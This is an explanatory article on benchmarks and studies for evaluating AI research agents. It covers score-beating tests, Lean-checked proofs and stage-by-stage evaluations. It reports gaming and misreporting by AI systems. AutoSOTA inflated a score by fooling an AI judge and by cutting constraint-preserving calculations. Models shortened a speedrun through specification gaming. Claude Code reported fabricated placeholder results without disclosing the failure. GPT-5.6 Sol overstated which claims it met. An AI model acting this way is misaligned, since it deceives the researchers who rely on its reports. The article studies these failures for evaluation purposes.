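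The first round of revisions does seem to have improved the papers. After it, the share of ICML-based papers that the Stanford reviewer accepted rose from 49% to 73%. The second round raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 80% to 94%, but the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer papers, so that round may mostly have tailored the papers to ScholarPeer.

Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of the papers with accepted papers written by humans. They rated the two groups equal overall, with ScientistTwo's papers slightly ahead on experiments and slightly behind on the soundness of their methods.

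The team then ran the four integrity checks developed for ScientistOne on the 49 ICML-based papers, and every paper passed. But ScientistTwo includes agents that look for three of the faults covered by these checks and remove them before the audit. Without those agents, 11 of 50 papers described a method that did not match the code, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, and one program broke the task's rules. The repairs evidently work, but the audit no longer measures how often the system makes these mistakes before repair.

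Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most of this evidence comes from ScientistTwo's developers, and they found no public release of the system. They also note that its tasks came with datasets and a metric that a program could calculate, whereas their own agents had neither. ScientistTwo's results are good evidence that an agent can improve existing machine-learning methods when it has working code and a clear measure of success. They don't show whether it could find a problem worth solving or decide how to measure progress on it.

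### What a better score can hide

An agent can raise a score without its new idea contributing anything. In one project, ScientistTwo's new method for analysing medical time series beat the published one on five of six measures. Ablations showed that the gain came from general changes to the training process, so the system rejected the method.

Nam and colleagues contrast this with AutoSOTA, another automated system, which tried to raise a single score on each of the same five ICLR papers. On the medical paper, it counted similar adjustments as a success. On another, it changed how a model's internal activity appeared to an AI judge without changing the model, and when AutoSOTA repeated the evaluation, the score was below the original. On a third, it made a program faster by cutting the calculations that kept its answers within required limits, and its target did not measure whether the answers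 still met those limits. Nam and colleagues are describing a competitor, but these are common risks of optimising a single number.

The kind of improvement also varies between models. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat the record they started from mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. A leaderboard would show only that all three had improved the time.

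Tuning can still be valuable. The AI company Hugging Face asked an agent to find a better mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text, with the model, training code, evaluation and computing budget all fixed. The agent had a budget of 11,000 hours of processor time and raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mixture that people had settled on after more than 200,000 hours. It also found flaws in the benchmarks, which someone who looked only at the final score would have missed.

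### When the published method is hidden

ScientistTwo starts from the method it has to beat. Other tests hide that method and ask whether an agent can find something as good.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five highlighted papers from 2025 conferences, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and processing materials-science texts. It keeps each paper's data, evaluation scripts and baselines but removes the new method. The agent has to propose its own method and test it within 12 to 24 hours on one GPU. The original scripts score the result, so no reviewer has to judge whether the idea sounds good.

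An agent running GPT-5 attempted each project three times. It beat the baselines in only one of the 15 runs, and on average it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. In the successful run, on a paper about explaining predictions from time series, it also beat the human authors' method. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 32%, and the range should be wider because the runs cover only five projects. A developer who published only the successful run would have had an impressive case study. The logs of the other runs show impatience, poor use of time and too much confidence in weak ideas, much as in the CRUX study.

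ScientistTwo's success rate of 80% is far higher than the ResearchGym agent's, but the studies differ too much for the two rates to show how much agents improved between them. ScientistTwo had to beat the published method, while the ResearchGym agent only had to beat older ones. But ScientistTwo could build on the published method, used newer models, and could try several ideas. It also cost about $3,800 per problem, compared with $10 to $20 for a ResearchGym run.

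*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a harder test from the research organisation Epoch AI. It tests whether an agent can match the gains from a recent machine-learning innovation that its model has never seen. The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of SDPO's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye's early answer is that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim otherwise.

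This result covers only one innovation, and an agent might do better on another. But it suggests that a clear metric and a large budget are not enough for an agent to make a substantial advance when it has to find the idea itself.

Scores from these tests are not directly comparable, because each study measures progress differently. Suppose a baseline scores 50, the hidden method scores 60 and the agent scores 51.5. Owen and Bye report the share of the hidden method's gain that the agent achieved, which here is 15%. ResearchGym's normalised score is the agent's score divided by the hidden method's, which is 86%. An agent that only reran the baseline would get 0% on the first measure and 83% on the second.

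### Rediscovering a known finding

*ResearchClawBench* extends this approach beyond machine learning. For each of its 40 tasks, experts chose a published paper and turned its main question into instructions. The agent receives the instructions, related papers and raw data, but not the paper itself. It has to analyse the data and write a report.

In one astronomy task, for example, the agent receives measurements of the mass and spin of two black holes and has to work out which masses are possible for a hypothetical kind of very light particle. The experts divided the original paper's results into items and gave each a weight. Reading the measurements correctly is worth 20% of the score, and calculating which particle masses the data exclude is worth 30%.

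A total of 50 means the report's evidence is as strong as the original paper's. Reports that go beyond the paper score higher, so an agent can in principle get credit for doing better than the authors. But the items come from what the authors did, and a judge still has to decide whether a different approach satisfies them.

The best of seven agents, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. Taking the best agent's score on each task raises the average only to 24.6, so the agents mostly struggled with the same tasks. The best of 17 language models tested in a simple scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 20.7. Common faults included using the wrong experimental procedure, presenting evidence that did not match the task, and leaving out the central scientific result.

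These scores reflect data analysis, some experimental design and the content of the report. The experts had already chosen the question, gathered the literature and made sure the data could answer it. An agent's choice of topic therefore can't explain a low score, and a high score wouldn't show that the agent could choose a good topic.

### When the answer is already published

Any test built on published papers risks contamination: the model may have seen the answer in training, or the agent may find it online.

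ResearchClawBench keeps the target paper out of the agent's files, but the scaffold for the 17 language models includes tools for searching the web and academic papers. Unless the evaluators block the paper and anything that describes it, a search for the research question might find the answer. The low scores suggest that such searches have not helped agents much so far. If scores rise, evaluators will need to find out whether agents have become better at research or at finding the paper.

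Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to keep their models from having seen the papers in training by choosing ones that probably appeared after that training ended. But models trained in late 2026 may well have seen papers from 2025, so later agents could score higher on ResearchGym partly from memory. Evaluators can replace old tasks with new ones, or compare an agent's scores on papers published before and after its model's training ended. They can also ask the model for the finding without giving it the data, and check the logs to see whether the agent opened the paper.

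ScientistTwo is supposed to know the published method, so the contamination risk is instead that someone has already published its improvement. It checks whether its ideas are new against only two papers found through Google, so the evidence that its improvements are original is weaker than the evidence that they raise scores.

### Proofs that a program can check

An open mathematical problem has no published solution for an AI system to recall, and a program can check a proposed proof. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in the formal language used by Lean, a proof checker. Lean then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

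In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually focused much less sharply than at their peak. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day.

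Mathematicians already knew that a proof of the local smoothing conjecture would matter, because the conjecture implies two other famous ones, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Earlier proofs covered local smoothing in two dimensions (2019) and Kakeya in three (2025), while OpenAI's proof of local smoothing covers every dimension. Nobody therefore had to judge whether the question was interesting, and Lean could check whether the proof was correct.

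Proofs that pass Lean's checks are very strong evidence that the models can solve hard problems. Lean rejects a faulty proof every time, so one can't pass by luck, as a weak paper might in peer review. Selective reporting can still exaggerate how often a model succeeds.

The number of attempts still matters for measuring reliability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major mathematical problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Brown did not say how many, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. He also said that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem, so it might have solved more with a larger budget.

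Solving a problem can also require original ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* explains that the model found an approach using algebraic number theory, which the mathematicians involved had considered unlikely. Nine of them checked and shortened the proof. But people had chosen the question and knew why it mattered. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, had listed it among Erdős's ten best problems only a month earlier.

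A checked proof is little evidence of how well an agent handles the other stages of research. It involves no experiments, so it can't show whether an agent would collect suitable data or notice a faulty measurement. Lean also doesn't check whether the accompanying paper is readable or states the same results as the formal proof. In December 2026, for example, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as a sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many, so readers need other grounds for accepting that broader claim.

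OpenAI acknowledges that much remains to be explained. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A proof can also be correct without citing anyone, and according to *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, outside researchers have to check whether the AI's work properly credits earlier people and ideas.

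### How the successes fit with the failures

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the experimental code for ScientistTwo and also produced the two papers that experts rejected in the CRUX study. GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics, but none of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* passed all three checks. These results are compatible because the agents had different tasks, scaffolds and judges.

| | ScientistTwo | CRUX study |
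|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Starting point | A published method with code and a benchmark | A research question and some background |
| Scaffold | Fixed steps, with a critic at most stages | General-purpose, with the agent planning its own work |
| If no idea works | The project ends | The agent still has to write a paper |
| Judges | Test scores, AI reviewers and nine people | Authors who had studied the same question |
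| Result | 86 of 107 methods improved | Both papers rejected |

The task is probably the most important difference between ScientistTwo and the CRUX agents. ScientistTwo can compare every idea with a known score on a suitable benchmark, so it learns quickly which ideas to keep. The CRUX agents had to design their own tests, and they abandoned promising ideas after weak tests. In mathematics, a model can also check a possible proof as it works. AI as Normal Technology notes that in many evaluations, agents have made progress on tasks like these, where success is easy to verify.

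The scaffold may also have helped. ScientistTwo's fixed steps require it to move from small tests to the full benchmark and to run ablations before writing, while the CRUX agents could skip similar work. But these steps suit a task with an agreed benchmark. Without one, they would be much harder to specify, and the critic would have no published score to compare with.

The standard of success also differs. ScientistTwo succeeds if it improves on an existing method by any convincing amount, while InnovationEval requires a gain as large as the one a new technique achieved. The CRUX reviewers wanted a new and well-supported answer to a broad question. They might have rejected some of ScientistTwo's papers too, since AI reviewers accept many papers that experts would not.

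Researchers could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could run ScientistTwo on the CRUX questions, or ask the people who wrote the 107 original papers to review its improvements. They could also give the same agent two versions of one project, one with a benchmark and a score to beat and one without. If the agent did well only on the first version, the difficulty would be deciding what to measure and when to change course.

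## Tracing a paper's weaknesses to single skills

When experts reject an agent's paper, its developers want to know which part of the agent to improve, and the verdict alone seldom tells them. Suppose a paper succeeds only if the literature review, the idea, the experiments and the writing all succeed, and that success at one stage doesn't change the odds at another. Two very different agents could then look the same:

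| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 90% | 70% |
| Ideation | 90% | 70% |
| Experimentation | 30% | 64% |
| Writing | 90% | 70% |
| Whole paper | 22% | 22% |
| Whole paper if experimentation rose to 90% | 66% | 31% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about 22% for both agents. Agent A has one serious weakness, while Agent B is mediocre at everything. Better experiments would triple A's success rate but raise B's to only 31%. A developer who saw only the verdicts on papers could hardly ever tell the agents apart, because their overall rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. Testing experimentation directly would distinguish them with about 30 tasks per agent.

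### When the stages affect one another

In practice, the stages are not independent. Suppose half of an agent's ideas are good, and its experiments succeed 80% of the time with a good idea but 20% of the time with a weak one. Overall, half of its experiments succeed. Multiplying the 50% rate of good ideas by the 50% rate of successful experiments predicts that 25% of projects will have both, but the true figure is 40%. An evaluator who looked only at the experiments might also tell the developers to improve the agent's coding, even though the experimental success rate would rise from 50% to 80% if all the ideas were good.

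Good writing can hide weak experiments. Suppose 40% of an agent's papers have sound experiments, and reviewers accept 90% of those papers and 20% of the rest. The overall acceptance rate is then 48%. If more fluent prose persuades reviewers to accept 50% of the unsound papers, the rate rises to 66%, although the experiments are no better.

In the ResearchFlow-Eval test, Jiang and colleagues ran several agents on a project from a published neuroscience paper. Two of the agents, DeepScientist and Codex, used GPT-5.5. The AI judges gave DeepScientist's experimental results 0 out of 100 in every evaluation, while Codex's averaged 25.6. Yet DeepScientist scored higher on writing, with 46.9 to Codex's 37.5.

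### Supplying a good input

Evaluators can look for a weak stage by replacing one stage's output with a good one and letting the agent finish the project. In the opening example, perfect experiments would raise Agent A's success rate to 73% and Agent B's to 34%. Dividing the original 22% by these new rates gives the agents' success rates at experimentation, 30% for Agent A and 64% for Agent B. The calculation is exact only if the stages are independent, but developers could still learn from a large jump where an improvement would help most.

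Nobody has good experiments ready for an idea that an agent has just come up with, so evaluators usually take their inputs from a published paper. Jiang and colleagues did this with three agents, and clean inputs raised every agent's overall score. The stage scores also suggest where the agents had gone wrong. The table shows averages over two runs and two AI judges. (The design scores with clean inputs and the average numbers of claims follow from the published results.)

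| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Kimi Code with K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and planning, end to end | 56 | 69 | 64 |
| Experiments, end to end | 41 | 53 | 58 |
| Design and planning, clean inputs | 77 | 73 | 73 |
| Experiments, clean inputs | 60 | 84 | 77 |
| Required claims met, end to end | 1.0 of 10 | 1.5 of 10 | 3.3 of 10 |
| Required claims met, clean inputs | 4.0 of 10 | 7.3 of 10 | 6.3 of 10 |

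When the three agents carried out the whole research process, they all scored lower on experiments than on design and planning. When given clean inputs in place of their own earlier work, Claude Code and Kimi Code scored higher on experiments than on design. Much of these two agents' apparent weakness at experiments may therefore have come from flaws in that earlier work.

However, agents given clean inputs also learned what the judges would check. They received the ten claims on which the judges scored their experiments, along with the criteria for meeting them, whereas an agent working end to end received a short brief and wrote its own claims. Each stage also started in a fresh workspace with its own time limit, and in the first run Codex worked four times as long in total as it had end to end. The experiments stage received clean versions of all the earlier stages together, so the comparison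 can't show whether the agent's own literature review, claims, method or plan had weakened its experiments. Replacing one of these at a time would show this, but would take many more runs.

### Swapping models between stages

Developers can also change the model that handles one stage and keep the rest of the system fixed. With three models and four stages, there are 81 possible combinations, but changing one stage at a time from a single starting system requires testing only nine.

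*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on single stages of research and on whole papers. It turned the themes of 201 machine-learning workshops into research tasks and divided the work into ideas, detailed proposals, experiments and writing. For the whole papers, each model produced its own ideas, proposals and text, but Claude Code always ran the experiments and another model always searched the literature. Two AI judges scored the work from 1 to 10.

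| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas (201 tasks) | 8.11 | 8.08 | 7.96 |
| Proposals (201 tasks) | 8.17 | 8.16 | 8.04 |
| Writing (10 tasks) | 5.90 | 6.60 | 6.50 |
| Whole paper (10 tasks) | 3.95 | 3.75 | 4.70 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest of the three for ideas and proposals but highest for whole papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for writing, but its papers scored lowest. The differences in the first two rows are tiny, and ten papers per model are too few to rank the models reliably. But a developer who chose a model by its stage scores would not have picked the one with the highest-scoring papers. The two judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they were also scoring their own work.

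The scores for ideas hardly differed between models. Six models averaged between 7.68 and 8.11, and Ministral-8B, which is far smaller than most of the others, scored lowest. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's size may not determine the quality of its ideas. The judges may also have been unable to tell good ideas from ones that merely sounded plausible, since nobody had tried most of them.

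The inputs for each stage affect what its score means. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the models' output from the previous stage, except for the experiments, for which they picked ten proposals by hand. All three writers therefore worked from the same experimental output, much of which was invalid. Even an excellent writer can't turn invalid results into a sound paper, so these scores may understate the models' writing ability.

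### Reading the logs

In eight of the ten tasks, Claude Code reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. Chen and colleagues traced one of these cases to its cause. A human reviewer of the paper thought the accuracy figures were unrealistic, and the AI judge found in the code that the results were invalid. In the logs, the researchers found that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead.

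For a developer, the log is much more useful than the reviewer's complaint because it shows both that the agent could not get its code to run and that it did not report the failure. A better software environment might fix the first fault without fixing the second. Chen and colleagues found that agents made up results even when their instructions forbade it.

Trehan and Chopra, the ResearchArena team and the CRUX team also relied on logs or code to explain many of the failures they described. But a log records only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise, so a reader who blames a failure on one decision is partly guessing. To test the explanation, the developer can restore the project to the point just before the decision, correct it, and run the agent again from there. The developer has to repeat this several times, because the agent might have done better on a second run even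 without the correction.

### Getting every part of an experiment right

Even a single stage combines several skills. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on experimentation, using 461 tasks from 51 papers presented at leading AI conferences. Each task supplied a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. The agent had to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. An AI judge compared the work with the original paper and code, and a separate program checked whether the agent's code ran. The table shows the results for the two best agents, which both used the OpenHands scaffold.

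| | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design criteria met | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Parts of the implementation correct | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Code ran | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion correct | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all fully correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All fully correct, and the code ran | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini are a real example of the problem with Agents A and B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better at writing and running code, and o3-mini was better at drawing conclusions, but they completed almost the same share of whole experiments. Multiplying each agent's scores for design, implementation and conclusions gives about 0.8% for both. This matches their low success rates only roughly, because the scores include partial credit.

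Kon and colleagues also applied their criteria one after another to tasks whose code they had run. The average score was 20.6% after a check for cheating and fake data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. Each check can remove only the attempts that passed the earlier ones, so the biggest drop does not identify the biggest weakness. Implementation would have accounted for more of the failures if they had checked it first.

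High scores on one part could also be misleading. The OpenHands agents often wrote plausible designs and code without running the experiment, so they earned partial credit for work they had not finished. The agents had at most 40 minutes per task and used models from early 2025 or before, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do. EXP-Bench also does not test reading the literature or choosing the question.

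### Following each claim through a project

A stage score can also hide which of a paper's conclusions are supported, so Jiang and colleagues followed individual claims through each run. Their neuroscience project was about predicting movement from brain recordings when the recorded neurons change from one session to the next. It had ten required claims, four about building the method and six about what experiments should show. For example, the method had to beat every comparable baseline for all three subjects, and it had to process data faster than the recordings came in.

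Each claim had a fixed success criterion and a list of other claims it depended on. The judge decided from the artifacts whether each criterion was met, and the agent's own announcements of success did not count.

The main judge, Claude Opus 5, judged that the nine systems met 14 of a possible 90 claims in the first run, 13 of them about building the method. The systems could often write the software but almost never showed that it worked as required. A single score for experimentation would not have shown this difference.

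GPT-5.6 Sol reported success on eight claims, but the judge confirmed only three. The agent chose the baselines for its comparison, and its method still lost to one of them on one subject, which is a failure under any criteria. It tested speed on data from only one subject and did not compare the time it reported with the length of the recording. Some of the mismatches between the agent's claims and the judge's findings arose because the agent did not know the exact criteria, so not all of them are evidence of exaggeration.

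Trying again seldom helped. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its accuracy score for one subject from 0.49 to 0.54 over six attempts but still did not meet the criterion. DeepScientist made 34 attempts in its first run and met no claims. In cases like these, giving the agent more time to repeat its experiments would probably not be enough.

The counts depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 5 counted 14 and 16 claims as met in the two runs, while GPT-6 Astra counted 5 and 9 for the same work. Some scores also contradict the judge's own counts. In the second run, Claude Opus 5 gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 out of 100 for completing its claims. That score requires meeting all ten criteria, but the same judge counted only three as met. GPT-6 Astra gave this work 55. The two judges ranked the nine systems in nearly the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the individual scores.

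Even the rankings may not carry over to another project. Jiang and colleagues built a second task, with 11 required claims, from a paper on time-series forecasting. They have published scores for it from one run and one judge. GPT-5.6 Sol met all 11 claims, while GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average score on the neuroscience project, met none. Clean inputs raised the overall scores again, but GPT-5.6 Sol met only nine with them. Two projects are too few to describe an agent's general strengths.

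### Single steps in real projects

Researchers often ask an agent for one piece of work in the middle of a project, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks based on such requests, taken from recordings of researchers' own sessions with AI agents. Each task starts with the project's files as they were at that point, including outdated versions and failed attempts, along with a summary of earlier instructions that still apply. Most stage tests use unusually clean inputs instead.

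An agent completes a task only if it satisfies every item on the task's checklist, which has about 16 items on average. GPT-6.1-Sol did best, satisfying 92.7% of the items and completing 66.2% of the tasks. If its failures on individual items had been independent, it would have completed only about 30% of tasks with 16 items. Its failures were clustered in certain tasks, which is another reason not to predict overall success by multiplying separate scores.

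Lin and colleagues labelled every item with one of seven research stages. An agent passes a stage of a task if it satisfies all the items for that stage.

| | Items per task | Average of seven models | GPT-6.1-Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature survey | 4.3 | 78% | 88% | 85% | 71% |
| Design | 6.5 | 59% | 73% | 76% | 48% |
| Data and software setup | 2.3 | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
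| Code | 6.8 | 71% | 85% | 77% | 74% |
| Running experiments | 5.2 | 57% | 77% | 67% | 47% |
| Analysis | 2.7 | 71% | 86% | 79% | 65% |
| Writing | 8.6 | 62% | 81% | 65% | 47% |

The models have different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than GPT-6.1-Sol on design but much worse on writing. Kimi K3 ranked third of the seven models on code but last on writing, so a test of coding alone would not have shown its weakness in writing.

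Comparisons between stages are harder to interpret. Data and software setup looks easiest partly because it has only about two items per task, which leaves fewer ways to fail. Running experiments does seem difficult, since the models passed it less often than the code stage even though it had fewer items. The results also reflect each model together with its scaffold, because GPT-6.1-Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. The judge, GLM-5.3, is from the same family as one of the models it scored.

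When Lin and colleagues counted only the requested deliverables and general professional standards, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each completed about 69% of tasks. The rates fell to 40%, 32% and 28% when they also counted requirements inherited from earlier instructions and existing files. Extra requirements can only lower a strict score, but these also revealed differences among models that had scored about the same. In one task, two agents both repaired a broken training program, but one also changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated its errors, so the program no longer followed the method in the project's reference paper.

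### Listing the skills

All these tests depend on dividing research into the right parts. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a much finer division, modelled on a US government database of occupations and their tasks. It lists more than 60 tasks at leading AI companies in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Its designers split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. For example, they separate monitoring a training run from keeping the hardware working.

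Epoch AI's researchers also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human help). These ratings are their own judgements, and they acknowledge that someone still has to measure how AI performs on each task. The list is most useful for finding what existing tests leave out. It may become less useful if AI systems start doing research differently from humans.

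OpenAI has applied this list to its own researchers' use of coding agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents working on their own completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

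News reports give more figures from the November update. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time but completed only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models.

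These figures come from real work, but researchers chose which tasks to delegate. They may give agents only the serving code that looks manageable, or keep the difficult monitoring for themselves, so the rates don't show how agents would do on all tasks of each kind. These choices also affect trends. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of this rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grew from half of the delegated work to three-quarters, the overall rate would rise from 52% to about 66% even if the agents didn't improve.

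The measurements are also uncertain. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The November rates count only what agents completed on their own, so they are better evidence of autonomy.

Credit for ideas is especially hard to assign. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra's initial training. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher said the main idea was human but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. If the people involved can't neatly divide the credit, a reviewer reading the final paper has little chance of doing so.

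### How much of the gap remains

Developers have much less reason to rely on finished papers than they did in 2024. They can now separately test how well an agent codes, runs experiments and analyzes results, and ARE-bench lets them do so in realistic, untidy projects. If an agent repeatedly fails to get its experiments running, these tests will show the problem faster and more precisely than a conference review.

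The biggest gap in these tests is in measuring how well an agent chooses what to study and judges whether an idea is worth pursuing. EXP-Bench supplies the research question, ResearchFlow-Eval's brief gives the main idea and suggests a type of model, and ARE-bench starts from a request by a researcher who has already decided what to do next. MLR-Bench asks for new ideas, but its judges gave nearly all the models the same score. The CRUX team considered poor judgement of this kind one of the main reasons its agents failed.

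Some abilities don't belong to any one stage. For example, after a disappointing result, a researcher has to decide whether to repair the experiment, change the method or go back for a new idea. An agent that receives clean inputs for one stage never faces that choice. ResearchFlow-Eval's end-to-end runs include it, but so far for only two projects.

Nobody has yet shown that stage scores predict how good an agent's papers will be. Only two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, were tested in both ARE-bench and *Into the Unknown*, the study in which scientists set the conditions for follow-up papers. Claude Opus 5.5 did better in both, but two models are far too few to test the relationship. A proper test would give a dozen or more agents both kinds of task, use the stage scores to predict which would write the best papers, and check those predictions on new projects judged by human experts.

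Until then, the two kinds of evidence work best together. After a rejection, a developer can use the logs to find the first stage that seems to have gone wrong, have an expert correct its output, and rerun the agent from that point several times. If these runs produce much better papers than several reruns without the correction, the developer has found a weakness worth fixing. If they don't, the cause probably lies elsewhere, or in more than one stage.
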